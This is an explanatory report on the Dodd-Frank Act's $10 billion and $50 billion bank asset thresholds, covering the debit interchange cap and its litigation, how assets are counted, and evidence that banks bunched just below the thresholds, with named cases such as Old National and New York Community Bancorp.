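# Bank asset thresholds under the Dodd-Frank Act and how banks stayed below them

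## What changed for a bank at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets

The U.S. Congress rewrote bank regulation after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 by passing the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act in 2010. Many of the act's requirements apply only once a bank's assets (its loans, securities, cash and other holdings) reach a set amount, called a threshold. The $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds came to matter most to mid-sized banks planning their growth.

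Few American banks are close to $10 billion or $50 billion in assets. In *Over the Line*, a Congressional Research Service guide to such thresholds, Labonte and Perkins (2021) counted over 5,000 banks at the end of 2020, with median assets of about $300 million and one bank above $3 trillion. Only a small group of regional lenders had grown close enough to either threshold to have to decide whether to stay below it.

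### Crossing $10 billion

A bank with $9.9 billion in assets is already heavily regulated. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examines its finances, and it must follow federal consumer law. *Regulatory Tripwires* (Zywicki, 2026), a white paper critical of the Dodd-Frank thresholds, acknowledges that a firm below a threshold still faces other regulators, state authorities and private lawsuits.

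When a bank crosses $10 billion in assets, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which the Act created, takes over as its main supervisor for consumer law. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, the bureau enforced nineteen sets of consumer regulations, and its manual for examiners ran to 924 pages.

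The bank's debit card income also falls. Each time a customer pays by card, the merchant's bank pays the customer's bank an interchange fee. Section 1075 of the Act, the Durbin Amendment, limits that fee on debit purchases, but only if the card's issuer has $10 billion or more in assets.

The bank must also run an annual company-run stress test. It projects its revenue, losses and capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first) under economic scenarios that its regulator supplies, some of them adverse, and publishes the results. Finally, if the bank's holding company (its parent corporation) has publicly traded shares, the holding company's board must set up a risk committee with at least one member who has experience managing risk at a large, complex firm.

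These rules cost some banks more than others. Examinations, stress tests and committees take up staff and management time, which costs any bank of this size roughly the same amount. But the debit cap reduces revenue on every debit card purchase, so a bank with a million checking customers loses a lot, while a commercial lender with few cardholders loses very little.

### Crossing $50 billion

At $50 billion the holding company came under the Federal Reserve's enhanced prudential standards, which were stricter rules on capital, liquidity, stress testing and planning for failure. It had to meet a leverage requirement, which measures capital against unweighted assets, and a risk-based requirement, which weights assets by their riskiness, so that a business loan counts for more than a Treasury bond. The liquidity rules required it to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to meet a rush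 of withdrawals. Each year it also had to write a resolution plan, or "living will", showing how it could go through bankruptcy quickly and in good order.

Banks with between $10 billion and $50 billion in assets ran their own stress tests. Above $50 billion, the Federal Reserve ran a supervisory stress test in addition to the bank's own, so the bank was no longer the only one that chose the assumptions. Capital and liquidity rules tightened further at $250 billion, according to Liberty Street Economics.

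The rules above are from the law as Congress passed it in 2010. The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (the 2018 Act) raised the $50 billion threshold to $100 billion and $250 billion and removed the company-run stress test at $10 billion. CFPB examination and the debit cap still begin at $10 billion.

### The debit fee cap and the lawsuits over it

The Durbin Amendment itself contains no price. It requires a debit interchange fee to be "reasonable and proportional" to the issuer's cost and leaves the Federal Reserve to write the standard. The Federal Reserve did so in 2011, in a rule with the name Regulation II:

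maximum fee = 21 cents + 0.05% of the purchase (+ 1 cent if the issuer meets fraud-prevention standards)

On a $40 purchase, 0.05% is 2 cents, so the bank can collect at most 23 cents, or 24 cents with the fraud adjustment. The cap is about half the average fee before the cap, according to Liberty Street Economics. The Federal Reserve has since proposed, but not adopted, a lower cap of 14.4 cents plus 0.04% of the purchase, with up to 1.3 cents more for fraud prevention, according to National Law Review's *Eighth Circuit Invalidates Federal Reserve's 21-Cent Debit Card Interchange Fee Cap*. For a $40 purchase, the proposed cap would be 16 cents, or 17.3 cents with the fraud adjustment.

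Merchants have attacked the 2011 formula as too generous to banks because of the costs it includes. The statute directs the Federal Reserve to consider the "incremental cost" of authorizing, clearing or settling a particular transaction, and to exclude costs that are not specific to one. Regulation II also let issuers recover fixed processing costs, fraud losses, transaction monitoring costs and network fees. Retailers challenged the rule and won in a Washington district court, but lost on appeal. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging Eighth Circuit to reverse vacatur* (2026) attributes that loss to *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The journal's publisher, the American Bankers Association, sided with the Federal Reserve.

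Corner Post, a truck stop and convenience store in North Dakota, opened in 2018 and sued over Regulation II in 2021. Two courts dismissed the suit as too late because they counted the six-year limit from 2011. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the limit runs from when the rule injures the plaintiff. The same year, in *Loper Bright*, the Court ended *Chevron* deference, the basis on which the rule had been upheld. The North Dakota district court struck down Regulation II on August 6, 2025, but suspended its order during the appeal "to prevent interchange transaction fees from becoming a completely unregulated market," as quoted in Mondaq's *ND District Court Invalidates Longstanding Debit Card Interchange Rule*.

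The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit affirmed unanimously on October 26, 2026. It read "incremental cost" as marginal cost, the added cost of processing one more debit purchase. As National Law Review recounts the opinion, a bank that buys fraud-detection software for a flat fee pays the same whether it handles one transaction or millions, so the cap cannot include that expense. The cap can include the expense if the bank instead pays an outside firm per transaction for the same service. The court also objected to a single cap for all issuers, because the same kind of expense can be fixed at one bank and incremental at another. It would allow the Federal Reserve to use a proxy, such as average variable cost, that reasonably reflects what issuers incur.

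The 21-cent formula still applies for now. National Law Review's *Eighth Circuit Vacates Federal Reserve's Debit-Card Interchange Fee Cap* explains that the ruling takes effect only when the court issues its mandate, the formal order that closes the appeal. The parties have 45 days to seek a rehearing, until December 10, 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Court strikes down debit-card swipe-fee cap, opening door to lower merchant costs*, and the mandate ordinarily follows a week after that deadline. A Kentucky district court upheld the same rule in 2025, and Pizzolato (2026), in *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks*, reported that the Sixth Circuit was due to hear that case in October. If the Sixth Circuit agrees with the Kentucky court, the two appeals courts will conflict and the question could return to the Supreme Court, as Cato Institute's *It's Time to Get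 Rid of Debit Fee Price Controls* notes.

The ruling concerns only how the Federal Reserve set the cap on debit card fees. The exemption for smaller issuers is in the statute. A new cap based on marginal cost would probably be below 21 cents, so a bank crossing $10 billion would lose more debit income than it does today. If the old rule lapsed without a replacement, crossing the threshold would not reduce debit income until the Federal Reserve wrote a new rule.

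### How regulators count the assets

Most of the Dodd-Frank thresholds use total consolidated assets, which means everything a banking group owns, including through its subsidiaries. The rules for whose assets count and on which dates differ by requirement, and they determine how easily a bank can stay below a threshold.

| Duty as first applied | Whose assets count | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
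| Debit interchange cap | The card issuer plus all its affiliates | $10 billion or more on December 31 | One December 31 below $10 billion |
| CFPB examination | The insured bank | Above $10 billion at four consecutive quarter-ends | Four consecutive quarter-ends at or below $10 billion |
| Company-run stress test | The bank and its holding company, each on its own consolidated total | Average of the latest four quarter-ends above $10 billion | Four consecutive quarter-ends at or below $10 billion |
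| Enhanced prudential standards | The holding company's consolidated total | Average of the latest four quarter-ends at $50 billion or more | Four consecutive quarter-ends below $50 billion |

If a parent company owns two banks with $6 billion in assets each, the debit cap applies to both, because an issuer has to add its affiliates' assets to its own. The parent has to run a stress test because its consolidated assets are about $12 billion, but neither bank has to run its own. The CFPB examines neither bank, so a group can avoid the bureau's examiners, but not the debit cap, by splitting its business between two bank charters. If one of the banks later passes $10 billion by itself, however, the bureau's authority extends to its affiliates too, including the smaller bank.

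The dates matter just as much, because the debit fee cap depends on a bank's assets at the end of the year. A bank could have $10.2 billion in assets in March, $10.3 billion in June and $10.4 billion in September, then sell some loans or move some large deposits elsewhere in December and close the year at $9.9 billion. It would be exempt from the cap for the coming year, and it could do the same thing the next December. If it closed the year above the threshold instead, it would have until the following July 1 to bring its fees under the cap.

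The bank's average assets over those four quarters are $10.2 billion, so the December reduction does not keep it below the stress-test threshold. Liberty Street Economics describes the trigger more loosely, as assets above $10 billion for four consecutive quarters. The December reduction would have avoided that trigger, but the rules that regulators issued in 2012 used the average. For CFPB examination, a single quarter-end below the threshold interrupts the count and delays the start of the bureau's oversight. Once that oversight has begun, the bank has to report four consecutive quarters at or below $10 billion before it returns to its previous examiner.

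A bank can therefore avoid the cap by shrinking for a few days at year-end, but it has to stay small to avoid the stress test. This affects efforts to detect avoidance from quarterly filings, because a bank that drops below the threshold only in December could report, for example, $10.3 billion in assets in the other three quarters.

### Why Congress used size, and why these numbers

Asset thresholds existed long before Dodd-Frank and appear throughout American bank law. Labonte and Perkins found them at amounts from $48 million to $700 billion. The usual argument for them is that small banks have fewer employees to handle compliance and mostly take deposits and make loans, and that the failure of any one of them is unlikely to destabilize the financial system. Size is also easy to check. A test based on a bank's complexity or its ties to other firms might measure risk better, but it would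 be easier to dispute and would give banks more room to restructure to avoid it.

Asset size is a rough proxy for risk. In its research, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation defines community banks by their lending, deposits and geography as well as their assets. Ten banks with more than $10 billion in assets met that definition at the end of 2020, including one with almost $23 billion, while 52 banks with less than $1.74 billion did not. For the debit cap, size hardly serves as a proxy for risk at all, because the Durbin Amendment regulates a price and its exemption spares smaller issuers a loss of income. Zywicki emphasizes this point, and he seems right that a bank's size, however well it predicts failure, is little guide to the proper fee on a $40 purchase.

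The Dodd-Frank Act gives no reason for setting thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion. Section 165, the source of the enhanced prudential standards, is meant to prevent or mitigate risks to the financial stability of the United States, but it does not explain how its threshold serves that purpose. Zywicki argues that Congress and regulators often failed to explain why a threshold served its objective, and he attributes many such figures to lobbying and compromise. He advocates repeal or reform, and writes for a research centre that takes money from firms on both sides of these questions. Labonte and Perkins, who write for Congress and take no side, also describe a system that grew "ad hoc", statute by statute. They mention one precedent for the lower figure, which is that the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller's office both use $10 billion as their cutoff for a community bank. That may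 be why the figure appealed to legislators, but it is a supervisory convention, and nobody has offered it as an estimate of the size at which a bank becomes dangerous.

Congress indexed neither threshold to inflation, although the $1.74 billion line in the FDIC's research definition and the asset threshold for mortgage-data reporting both rise with prices. A fixed threshold shrinks in real terms every year. Zywicki's most extreme example is the requirement that banks report cash transactions above $10,000, a figure set in 1970 that would exceed $80,000 today if adjusted for inflation. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets will eventually cross the $10 billion threshold if its loans and deposits merely keep pace with prices, so it has to shrink in real terms to stay below.

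### Why a duty that arrives all at once leads to bunching

A hypothetical bank earns $1 million a year on each extra $100 million of assets, and the duties that apply at $10 billion would cost it $5 million a year as soon as it crossed the threshold. If it grows by $100 million from just under the threshold, it gains $1 million a year and loses $5 million. It has to reach about $10.5 billion before the added earnings cover the cost of the duties. If demand would let it grow only to $10.3 billion, it does better to stop at $9.99 billion. If demand would let it reach $15 billion, the added earnings would far exceed the $5 million, so it keeps growing.

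A duty that phased in would give banks no reason to stop at $9.99 billion in particular. If the charge started at zero and rose by $100,000 a year for each $100 million above the threshold, every further $100 million would still bring in $900,000 after the charge. The incentive to stay just below the threshold comes from the sudden jump in cost, which Labonte and Perkins call a "cliff" effect.

If the threshold is a cliff, banks that would otherwise have had between $10 billion and $10.5 billion in assets gather just below it, leaving fewer banks just above. Economists use the term "bunching" for an excess of banks just below a threshold, compared with the distribution expected without it. Smaller banks outnumber larger ones at almost every size, so finding more banks at $9.8 billion than at $10.2 billion is evidence of bunching only if the difference is larger than expected without the threshold.

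The break-even point varies from bank to bank. A bank with heavy debit card income loses more by crossing $10 billion than a bank with little, so it has to grow further past the threshold before crossing is profitable. Crossing quickly through an acquisition also makes more financial sense than growing slowly. A bank that buys a competitor and goes from $9.8 billion to $13 billion in a day avoids the range where the duties cost more than the growth brings in.

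Whether any of this is a defect depends on the threshold's purpose. Jeremy Stein, then a Federal Reserve governor, likened capital requirements that rise with size to a progressive tax on bank size. A government that regards very large banks as dangerous might welcome some of them limiting their growth. Liberty Street Economics extends Stein's argument to other rules that depend on size, but acknowledges that nobody considers a $10 billion bank important to the financial system as a whole. The argument may have some merit at $50 billion and above. At $10 billion, it would need a reason to think the public is worse off when a bank has $10.3 billion in assets than when it has $9.9 billion.

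## What banks reported about the cost of crossing and how they stayed below

Old National Bancorp, a bank in Evansville, Indiana, had $9.65 billion in assets in late 2013 and was still buying other banks. It expected to lose $2 million to $3 million a quarter in debit interchange fees once it crossed $10 billion. Its chief executive, Robert Jones, called a bank slightly above the threshold "half-pregnant". He thought Old National would have to reach $12 billion to $12.5 billion, at least $2 billion above the threshold, to recoup the lost fees and give shareholders some value, according to Haslett and Clark in *Banks' $10 billion question*.

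### What banks expected to lose in debit fees

Haslett and Clark wrote for SNL Financial, a banking data company. About a year later Haslett and Khan, in *Crossing $10 billion line*, collected estimates from three more banks. S&P Global, which now owns SNL, published an estimate from OceanFirst in 2021, and Seay and Tariq (2022) took another from an earnings call by OFG Bancorp of Puerto Rico.

| Bank | Assets | Expected yearly loss of interchange fees | Loss as a share of assets |
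|---|---|---|---|
| Old National | $9.65 billion, late 2013 | $8–12 million | 0.08–0.12% |
| First Midwest | $9.10 billion, September 2014 | $7–9 million before tax | 0.08–0.10% |
| Bremer | $8.92 billion, September 2014 | About $4 million before tax | 0.04% |
| First Interstate | $8.48 billion, September 2014 | About $5 million after tax | 0.06% |
| OceanFirst | Above $10 billion, 2021 | About $4 million | 0.04% or less |
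| OFG | Just under $10 billion, December 2021 | About $10 million | About 0.1% |

Old National's yearly figure is four times its quarterly figure. First Interstate's $5 million after tax would be about $7.7 million before tax at the 35% federal rate of the time, or 0.09% of its assets.

Size alone does not explain the differences in expected losses. Bremer and First Midwest had almost the same assets, but First Midwest expected to lose about twice as much. Texas Capital Bancshares passed $10 billion in assets in the last quarter of 2012 and kept growing. An analyst told Haslett and Clark that the bank had no "meaningful" interchange fees to lose.

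A bank can calculate its lost debit fees fairly accurately. According to Banking Exchange's *Durbin amendment pushes bank growth*, the cap cut the average fee from about 44 cents to 24 cents, so a bank loses about 20 cents per purchase. At that rate, First Midwest's estimate implies 35 million to 45 million debit purchases a year, which the bank could check against its own records.

Bankers who wanted Congress to raise the threshold had a reason to exaggerate what it cost them, but they were also speaking to shareholders and had a reason to sound in control. Bremer's chief financial officer, Mitch Bleske, called his bank's loss "manageable". Investors can sue a public company over false statements in its securities filings or on its earnings calls, which discourages companies from making figures up. All six figures in the table are forecasts, however, and the deterrent is weaker for those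 because American law protects many of them if the company gives adequate warnings. Most of the figures also come from press coverage, which lawyers vet less closely than an annual report.

The figures' omissions are probably a bigger problem than exaggeration. First Midwest assumed it would do nothing to replace the lost income, and Haslett and Clark describe Old National's estimate as a gross loss. Banks can raise account fees or cut card rewards, so the effect on profit would be smaller than the table suggests.

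### What they spent on compliance

Banks gave far fewer figures for compliance costs. First Interstate told Haslett and Khan that it was hiring a senior compliance officer with experience at a larger bank, had bought ready-made stress-testing software and had set up a task force of directors and executives. It did not say what any of this cost. Investors Bancorp of New Jersey, one of the first banks to cross after the Dodd-Frank Act, also enlarged its compliance department. Its examiners had reviewed the books after each quarter but began working around the clock.

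United Community Banks of Georgia crossed $10 billion in 2016. Its chief executive, Jimmy Tallent, put the combined cost of compliance and lost debit fees at about $3 million a quarter, according to Bank Director's *Blowing the Lid off of M&A*. In the same article, Tom Killian of the investment bank Sandler O'Neill gave a rule of thumb that crossing costs about 0.1% of assets, or $10 million a year for a bank just over the threshold. If that covers all the costs of crossing, a bank with Bremer's debit business would be spending about $6 million a year on compliance, and one with OFG's would be spending almost nothing. The rule is too rough to separate the two costs at any particular bank.

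Banks also do some of their compliance spending before they reach the threshold. William Haas, an official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told Haslett and Clark that the agency starts to move banks into its program for mid-sized institutions at $8 billion or $9 billion in assets. It offered a handful of banks near $10 billion a practice review of their stress tests a year early, and about half accepted. First Interstate was hiring and buying software when it had $8.48 billion in assets. Old National had run its own stress tests since it repaid the government's rescue money from the financial crisis, and its head of investor relations said that two of its senior executives loved the process.

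A bank that stops at $9.9 billion in assets keeps all its debit income, but it cannot recover what it has already spent preparing to cross the threshold. Lost debit fees are therefore more likely than compliance costs to cause bunching below the threshold.

### The loss across all large banks

Liberty Street Economics, citing a study by Federal Reserve economists, reported a much larger loss. It wrote that the cap cost banks with more than $10 billion in assets about $10 billion a year in total, even after allowing for increases in other fees. The study appears to be *Bank Profitability and Debit Card Interchange Regulation* (2013), by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech. Two of them worked at the Federal Reserve and one at the Treasury.

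Kay and colleagues used quarterly reports from 2008 to mid-2013 to compare the change in income at banks above $10 billion in assets with the change at smaller banks (a difference-in-differences analysis). Interchange income at the larger banks fell by about 34% relative to the smaller ones. In their March 2014 revision, they estimated that the cap was poised to reduce large banks' income by "nearly $14 billion a year", and that higher deposit fees made up for about 30% of the lost interchange income. Subtracting 30% from $14 billion leaves a loss of $9.8 billion, which is presumably where the $10 billion loss figure came from.

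The $14 billion is hard to reconcile with the size of the market. *The Impact of Price Controls in Two-sided Markets* (Manuszak and Wozniak, 2017) reports that card issuers of every size collected just over $16 billion in debit interchange fees in 2009, on 37.6 billion purchases. Halving the fee on all of those purchases would have cost issuers about $8 billion. Card use was growing, but even a loss of 20 cents on each of 50 billion purchases a year would total only $10 billion, and some purchases were on cards from exempt banks.

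Kay and colleagues' published averages also suggest a lower figure. The 47 large banks with complete data earned an average of $115 million from interchange, including some credit card fees, in the last quarter of 2010. At that rate, they earned about $21.6 billion a year in total, and a 34% fall would be about $7.4 billion. Adding the large banks with missing data would raise that somewhat.

Other estimates are closer to $7 billion than to $14 billion:

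- ABA Banking Journal (2024), published by the banks' own trade association, cites a loss of $5.5 billion a year from a review by Nick Bourke, a former consumer finance director at the Pew Charitable Trusts.
- *The Impact of the Durbin Amendment on Banks, Merchants, and Consumers* puts the fall in bank revenue at $6.5 billion a year.
- Evans, Chang and Joyce (2015), in *The Impact of the U.S. Debit-Card Interchange Fee Regulation on Consumer Welfare*, estimated that merchants' costs of taking debit cards fell by more than $7 billion a year.
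- Zywicki gives a range of $6.5 billion to $9.4 billion.

It is less clear how much of the loss banks recovered. When the study appeared in a journal, Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech (2018), in *Competition and complementarities in retail banking*, reported that large banks had made up more than 90% of the lost income through deposit fees, three times the share in the 2014 revision. The earlier calculation shows how easily the answer can move:

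share recovered = (rise in deposit fees × ratio of deposit fees to interchange income) ÷ fall in interchange income

Deposit fees had risen by 4%, according to a 2014 estimate. Large banks earned 2.79 times as much from deposit fees as from interchange, and interchange income had fallen by 34%, so they recovered 0.04 × 2.79 ÷ 0.34, or about 33%, of the lost interchange income. Each additional percentage point of increase in deposit fees adds about 8 points to the share recovered, so a rise of 11% would give 90%. On a gross loss of $7 billion a year, the net loss would be about $4.9 billion if banks recovered 30% and $700 million if they recovered 90%. Both are well below $10 billion, and the figure in the New York Fed post is probably much too high.

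Account prices suggest that large banks recovered a substantial part of the lost revenue. Manuszak and Wozniak estimated that without the cap, about 65% of basic checking accounts at large banks would have had no monthly fee. The actual share was 30%. Where large banks did charge a monthly fee on these accounts, it rose by $1.34, or 20%, and the balance needed to avoid it rose by more than $400. Bourke expected the lower cap that the Federal Reserve has proposed to cost banks another $3 billion a year. He expected them to recover between half and two-thirds of that, with $1.3 billion coming from monthly fees and $250 million to $700 million from other charges. That share falls between the estimates in the two versions of the study by Kay and colleagues.

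A bank that can pass the loss on to its depositors has little reason to stay small. However, the averages include the country's largest banks, and a regional lender that raises its fees may lose customers to an exempt bank nearby. In the 2014 revision, the rise in deposit fees was smaller among banks near $10 billion and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but Kay and colleagues reported in 2018 that their results also held near the threshold. If Old National had expected to recover 90% of its loss, it would have been giving up assets to save about $1 million a year. Its managers must have expected to recover much less, or have had other reasons to wait.

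### How named banks stayed below

A bank that sells loans for cash has the same total assets until it uses the cash to repay a debt or pay out deposits. If it sells $300 million of mortgages and uses the cash this way, its assets and liabilities each fall by $300 million, and it loses the interest on the mortgages.

To stay below $10 billion, Old National reduced its investment portfolio and sold leases, some mortgages and other low-yielding assets, Jones told Haslett and Clark. He said that the bank would end 2013 below the threshold but could cross it in the first half of 2014 and reach $12 billion by the end of that year. By September 2014 it had $11.18 billion in assets and expected the cap on debit fees to apply from July 2015. Because the cap depends on year-end assets, finishing 2013 below the threshold gave Old National another year of full debit fees, even though it crossed soon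 afterwards. The bank estimated that the extra year was worth $8 million to $12 million.

First Midwest, near Chicago, planned to raise its earnings without growing. Its chief executive, Michael Scudder, told Haslett and Khan that the bank could replace low-yielding securities with loans that paid more. Loans then equaled 85.6% of deposits, and he thought the figure could rise to between 90% and 95%. He also said that he would time an acquisition to avoid a year-end if he could, but would not give up a good one because of its timing.

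OFG had more than $10 billion in assets for most of 2021 but finished the year below that threshold, which its chief executive said would postpone the debit cap until at least 2023. Its assets fell by 6.7% in the last quarter, and Seay and Tariq attribute part of the fall to a 36.5% drop in its loans under the Paycheck Protection Program, a pandemic scheme in which the government repaid many of the loans. OFG benefited from the year-end rule, but it may not have had to do much to get below the threshold, and the decline alone does not prove that it shrank on purpose.

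Cases of banks turning customers away are harder to document. James Reske, chief financial officer of First Commonwealth Financial of Pennsylvania, said on an earnings call that the bank had $9.55 billion in assets at the end of 2021 and planned to stay below $10 billion through the end of 2023. He added that he did not expect much growth in 2022 except through acquisitions. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the bank had decided to hold back or was forecasting weak demand.

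A bank can also stay below a threshold by reducing its deposits, since each dollar deposited adds a dollar to its assets, usually as cash at first. It can encourage large depositors to leave by paying less interest than its competitors. It can also keep the customers but place their money at other banks through a deposit network, which adds the deposits to those banks' assets instead. Either method can work within days, which is useful when the test depends on a single date. But none of the bankers quoted by Haslett and her two co-authors described using either one, so the case for these methods is based on how bank accounting works, not on a named example.

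*Banks Weigh Costs of $10B Threshold as Growth Opportunities Emerge*, a 2026 note from IntraFi, which runs one of these deposit networks, cites S&P Global's count of banks near the threshold. Sixteen community banks had between $9 billion and $10 billion in assets, six of them had more than $9.9 billion, and several were deliberately delaying crossing $10 billion. If the sixteen had been spread evenly over that range, only one or two would have been above $9.9 billion. This suggests that banks were holding their assets just below the threshold, but the sample is very small.

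These cases show that some banks avoided the threshold, but they are little evidence of how many did, because reporters look for banks with something to say about it and many banks did not try to stay below it. Investors Bancorp crossed in 2011 and had $17.83 billion in assets by September 2014. S&T Bancorp had $9.72 billion in early 2025, and its chief executive told S&P Global that it was ready to cross later that year with or without an acquisition.

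Kay and colleagues looked for avoidance across the industry and found none. Of the 35 to 38 banks in their data each year with $5 billion to $10 billion in assets, three crossed $10 billion in 2009 and two crossed in each of the next three years. With so few crossings, a handful of banks could have deliberately stayed below the threshold without visibly changing the total. The data on crossings also ended in 2012, a year before Old National finished below the threshold.

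### New York Community Bancorp at $49 billion

Crossing $50 billion subjected a bank to the cost of the enhanced prudential standards, but it lost no further interchange income because the debit cap already applied from $10 billion. Bank Director reported that New York Community Bancorp, a large real estate lender, kept its assets at around $49 billion for several years while it waited for a chance to move well past the threshold. In 2016 the company estimated that crossing would cost it $26 million, or 5 cents a share.

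That is presumably a yearly figure, since companies usually report earnings per share by the year. It comes to about 0.05% of assets, half of Killian's rule of thumb for crossing $10 billion. It may not have been the whole cost, because the liquidity rules would have required the company to hold more low-yielding securities, and it might have had to cut its dividend. Collyn Gilbert, an analyst who followed the company, thought banks feared the extra scrutiny as well as the expense.

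In early 2017, when Congress was considering a higher threshold, the company's chief financial officer, Thomas Cangemi, told investors that if the $50 billion threshold rose to $250 billion, "we will be very active on growing our balance sheet." Although he had an obvious interest in encouraging Congress, his statement and the company's several years near $49 billion in assets are good evidence that the threshold was limiting the company's growth.

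### Why financial technology firms use small banks

Some banks below $10 billion also earn money from the exemption by partnering with financial technology firms, or fintechs. Many fintechs offer customers an account and a debit card through a phone app but are not banks. Card networks require participants to be deposit-taking institutions, as Kay and colleagues note, so a fintech needs a partner bank. The bank holds the customers' money and issues the cards, while the fintech finds the customers and runs the app.

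If the partner bank is exempt from the debit cap, so are the fintech's cards. A fintech that only has a contract with the bank is not an affiliate, so its assets do not count toward the bank's threshold, and even a very large technology company could put its name on exempt cards. The difference in fees gives fintechs a strong incentive to choose a small bank, and Zywicki describes these partnerships as "designed largely to avoid the $10 billion cliff". That may overstate the role of the threshold, because a large bank with its own app also has less reason to help a competitor.

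This depends on the card networks paying exempt banks more. Before the cap, each network used the same fee schedule for every bank. The amendment's sponsor, Senator Richard Durbin, assured other lawmakers in 2010 that small institutions "would not lose any interchange revenues that they currently receive." Nothing guaranteed that the networks would keep separate rates for them, but all of them did, and Manuszak and Wozniak report no material change in exempt banks' average fees. In a preliminary analysis of New England banks, Mauricio's *The Durbin Amendment and First District Banks* found that interchange revenue fell at large banks but not significantly at small ones.

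The Electronic Payments Coalition, which lobbies for card issuers and networks, disagrees. It claims that exempt issuers earned over $15 billion less between 2011 and 2023 than they would have at the old rates. It blames another part of the Durbin Amendment, which gave merchants more choice over the network that processes a purchase and so put pressure on small banks' fees. The claimed loss averages a little over $1 billion a year. If the coalition is right, an exempt card is worth less than the pre-cap average of 43 cents a purchase would suggest, though probably still more than a card under the cap.

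Suppose a fintech has one million cardholders who each make twenty $40 purchases a month, or 240 million purchases a year. An exempt bank would collect 43 cents per purchase, or about $103 million a year. Under the cap, it would collect 23 cents per purchase, or about $55 million. The bank and the fintech divide the money by private contract. If the exempt bank kept 5 cents per purchase for holding the accounts and overseeing the program, it would earn $12 million a year, as much as Old National's highest estimate of what it would lose by crossing. The fintech would receive the other 38 cents, which it could use to offer accounts without monthly fees.

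If that bank crossed $10 billion and kept its 5 cents, the fintech's share would fall from 38 cents to 18. The fintech would have good reason to move its cards to a smaller bank, and the first bank could lose the whole $12 million. A bank that issues cards for a fintech therefore has more to lose from crossing than one that issues cards only to its own customers.

Exempt banks also gained from the cap because they could raise their account fees when competing large banks raised theirs. Manuszak and Wozniak estimated that free basic checking accounts became 35.2% less common at large banks and 15.5% less common at exempt banks whose competitors were all subject to the cap. A bank just under $10 billion in assets could therefore collect full interchange fees and also charge its depositors more.

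A successful fintech partnership also brings the bank closer to the threshold. If the million cardholders kept an average of $1,000 each in their accounts, the bank's deposits and assets would each grow by $1 billion. To keep the higher card fees, a bank that started with $9.5 billion in assets would have to sell other assets, turn away deposits or place the fintech customers' money at other banks.

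## How bank sizes clustered below the thresholds

Regulatory filings can show how common avoidance was because they cover the whole industry, not just a few named banks. Large banks and their holding companies report their assets every quarter. If many banks were avoiding the $10 billion threshold, the filings should list more banks just below it and fewer just above it than before the Dodd-Frank Act.

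### How to read a cumulative distribution

Economists usually look for this pattern in a cumulative distribution, which gives the share of banks at or below each size. For example, ten banks might be spread evenly between $9 billion and $11 billion, with assets of $9.1 billion, $9.3 billion and so on up to $10.9 billion. Half of them would have less than $10 billion. If costly duties began at $10 billion, the banks that would have had $10.1 billion, $10.3 billion and $10.5 billion might all stay at $9.9 billion instead.

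| Assets | Share of banks at or below, no threshold | Share of banks at or below, with threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $9.5 billion | 30% | 30% |
| $9.8 billion | 40% | 40% |
| $10.0 billion | 50% | 80% |
| $10.5 billion | 80% | 80% |
| $11.0 billion | 100% | 100% |

The two columns differ only around the threshold. On a graph, the line for banks facing the threshold rises steeply just below $10 billion, stays flat just above it, and then rejoins the other line. With so few banks, the shape of a bar chart of the same data would depend heavily on where each bar's size range began and ended.

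### The evidence at $10 billion

Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang of the New York Fed used this method in the Liberty Street Economics post on the $10 billion threshold. They collected every quarter in which a bank had between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets, from roughly five years before the Act to five years after it. The share of these observations below $10 billion rose from 48% before the Act, when the line was nearly straight, to 77% after it.

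Morgan and Yang compared the two distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions and estimates how likely chance alone is to produce a gap that large. At $10 billion the gap was 29 percentage points, and they rejected the hypothesis that the distributions were the same with 99% confidence. They found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion. A change that affected banks of every size, such as weak loan demand after the financial crisis, would be unlikely to shift the distribution only around $10 billion.

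Banks just below $10 billion in assets became less likely to cross that threshold after the Act. Before it, banks that had at least $9 billion but less than $10 billion in a given quarter spent the next four quarters above $10 billion in 25 of 167 cases, or 15%. Afterwards, they did so in 16 of 217 cases, or about 7%. The fall was statistically significant at the 95% level in a logit model, which estimates the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. If those rates held steady, a bank in this range would have taken about 20 months on average to cross before the Act, and almost three and a half years after it.

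Morgan and Yang did not report the same crossing test for any other asset size, so slower growth across the industry could explain some of this fall.

*Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision* (Hou and Warusawitharana, 2018) reached a similar result with different years and a wider range. It counted the holding companies within 20% above or below each threshold.

| Threshold | Period | Average number just below | Average number just above | Average ratio |
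|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Mid-2003 to early 2006 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| $10 billion | 2015 to 2017 | 22.6 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| $50 billion | Mid-2003 to early 2006 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| $50 billion | 2015 to 2017 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

The last column averages the ratios from each quarter, so it differs from the average number of companies below the threshold divided by the average number above it. At $10 billion, the number of companies just below the threshold more than doubled, while the number just above it fell slightly. If the old ratio of 1.2 had held, about 17 of the 31 companies in the range would have been below the threshold instead of 23. The difference of about six companies is large for a group of this size, but tiny for an industry of more than 5,000.

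Kay and colleagues found no avoidance at $10 billion, which conflicts with these results, as Hou and Warusawitharana acknowledge in a footnote. The studies cover different years, which may explain most of the conflict. Kay and colleagues counted crossings from 2009, so their only full year before the Act was one when the recession was already holding back growth. Morgan and Yang's comparison starts around 2005, when banks were crossing more often. Hou and Warusawitharana's later period also begins more than four years after the Act, so banks had had longer to adjust.

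### Why $20 billion and $40 billion matter

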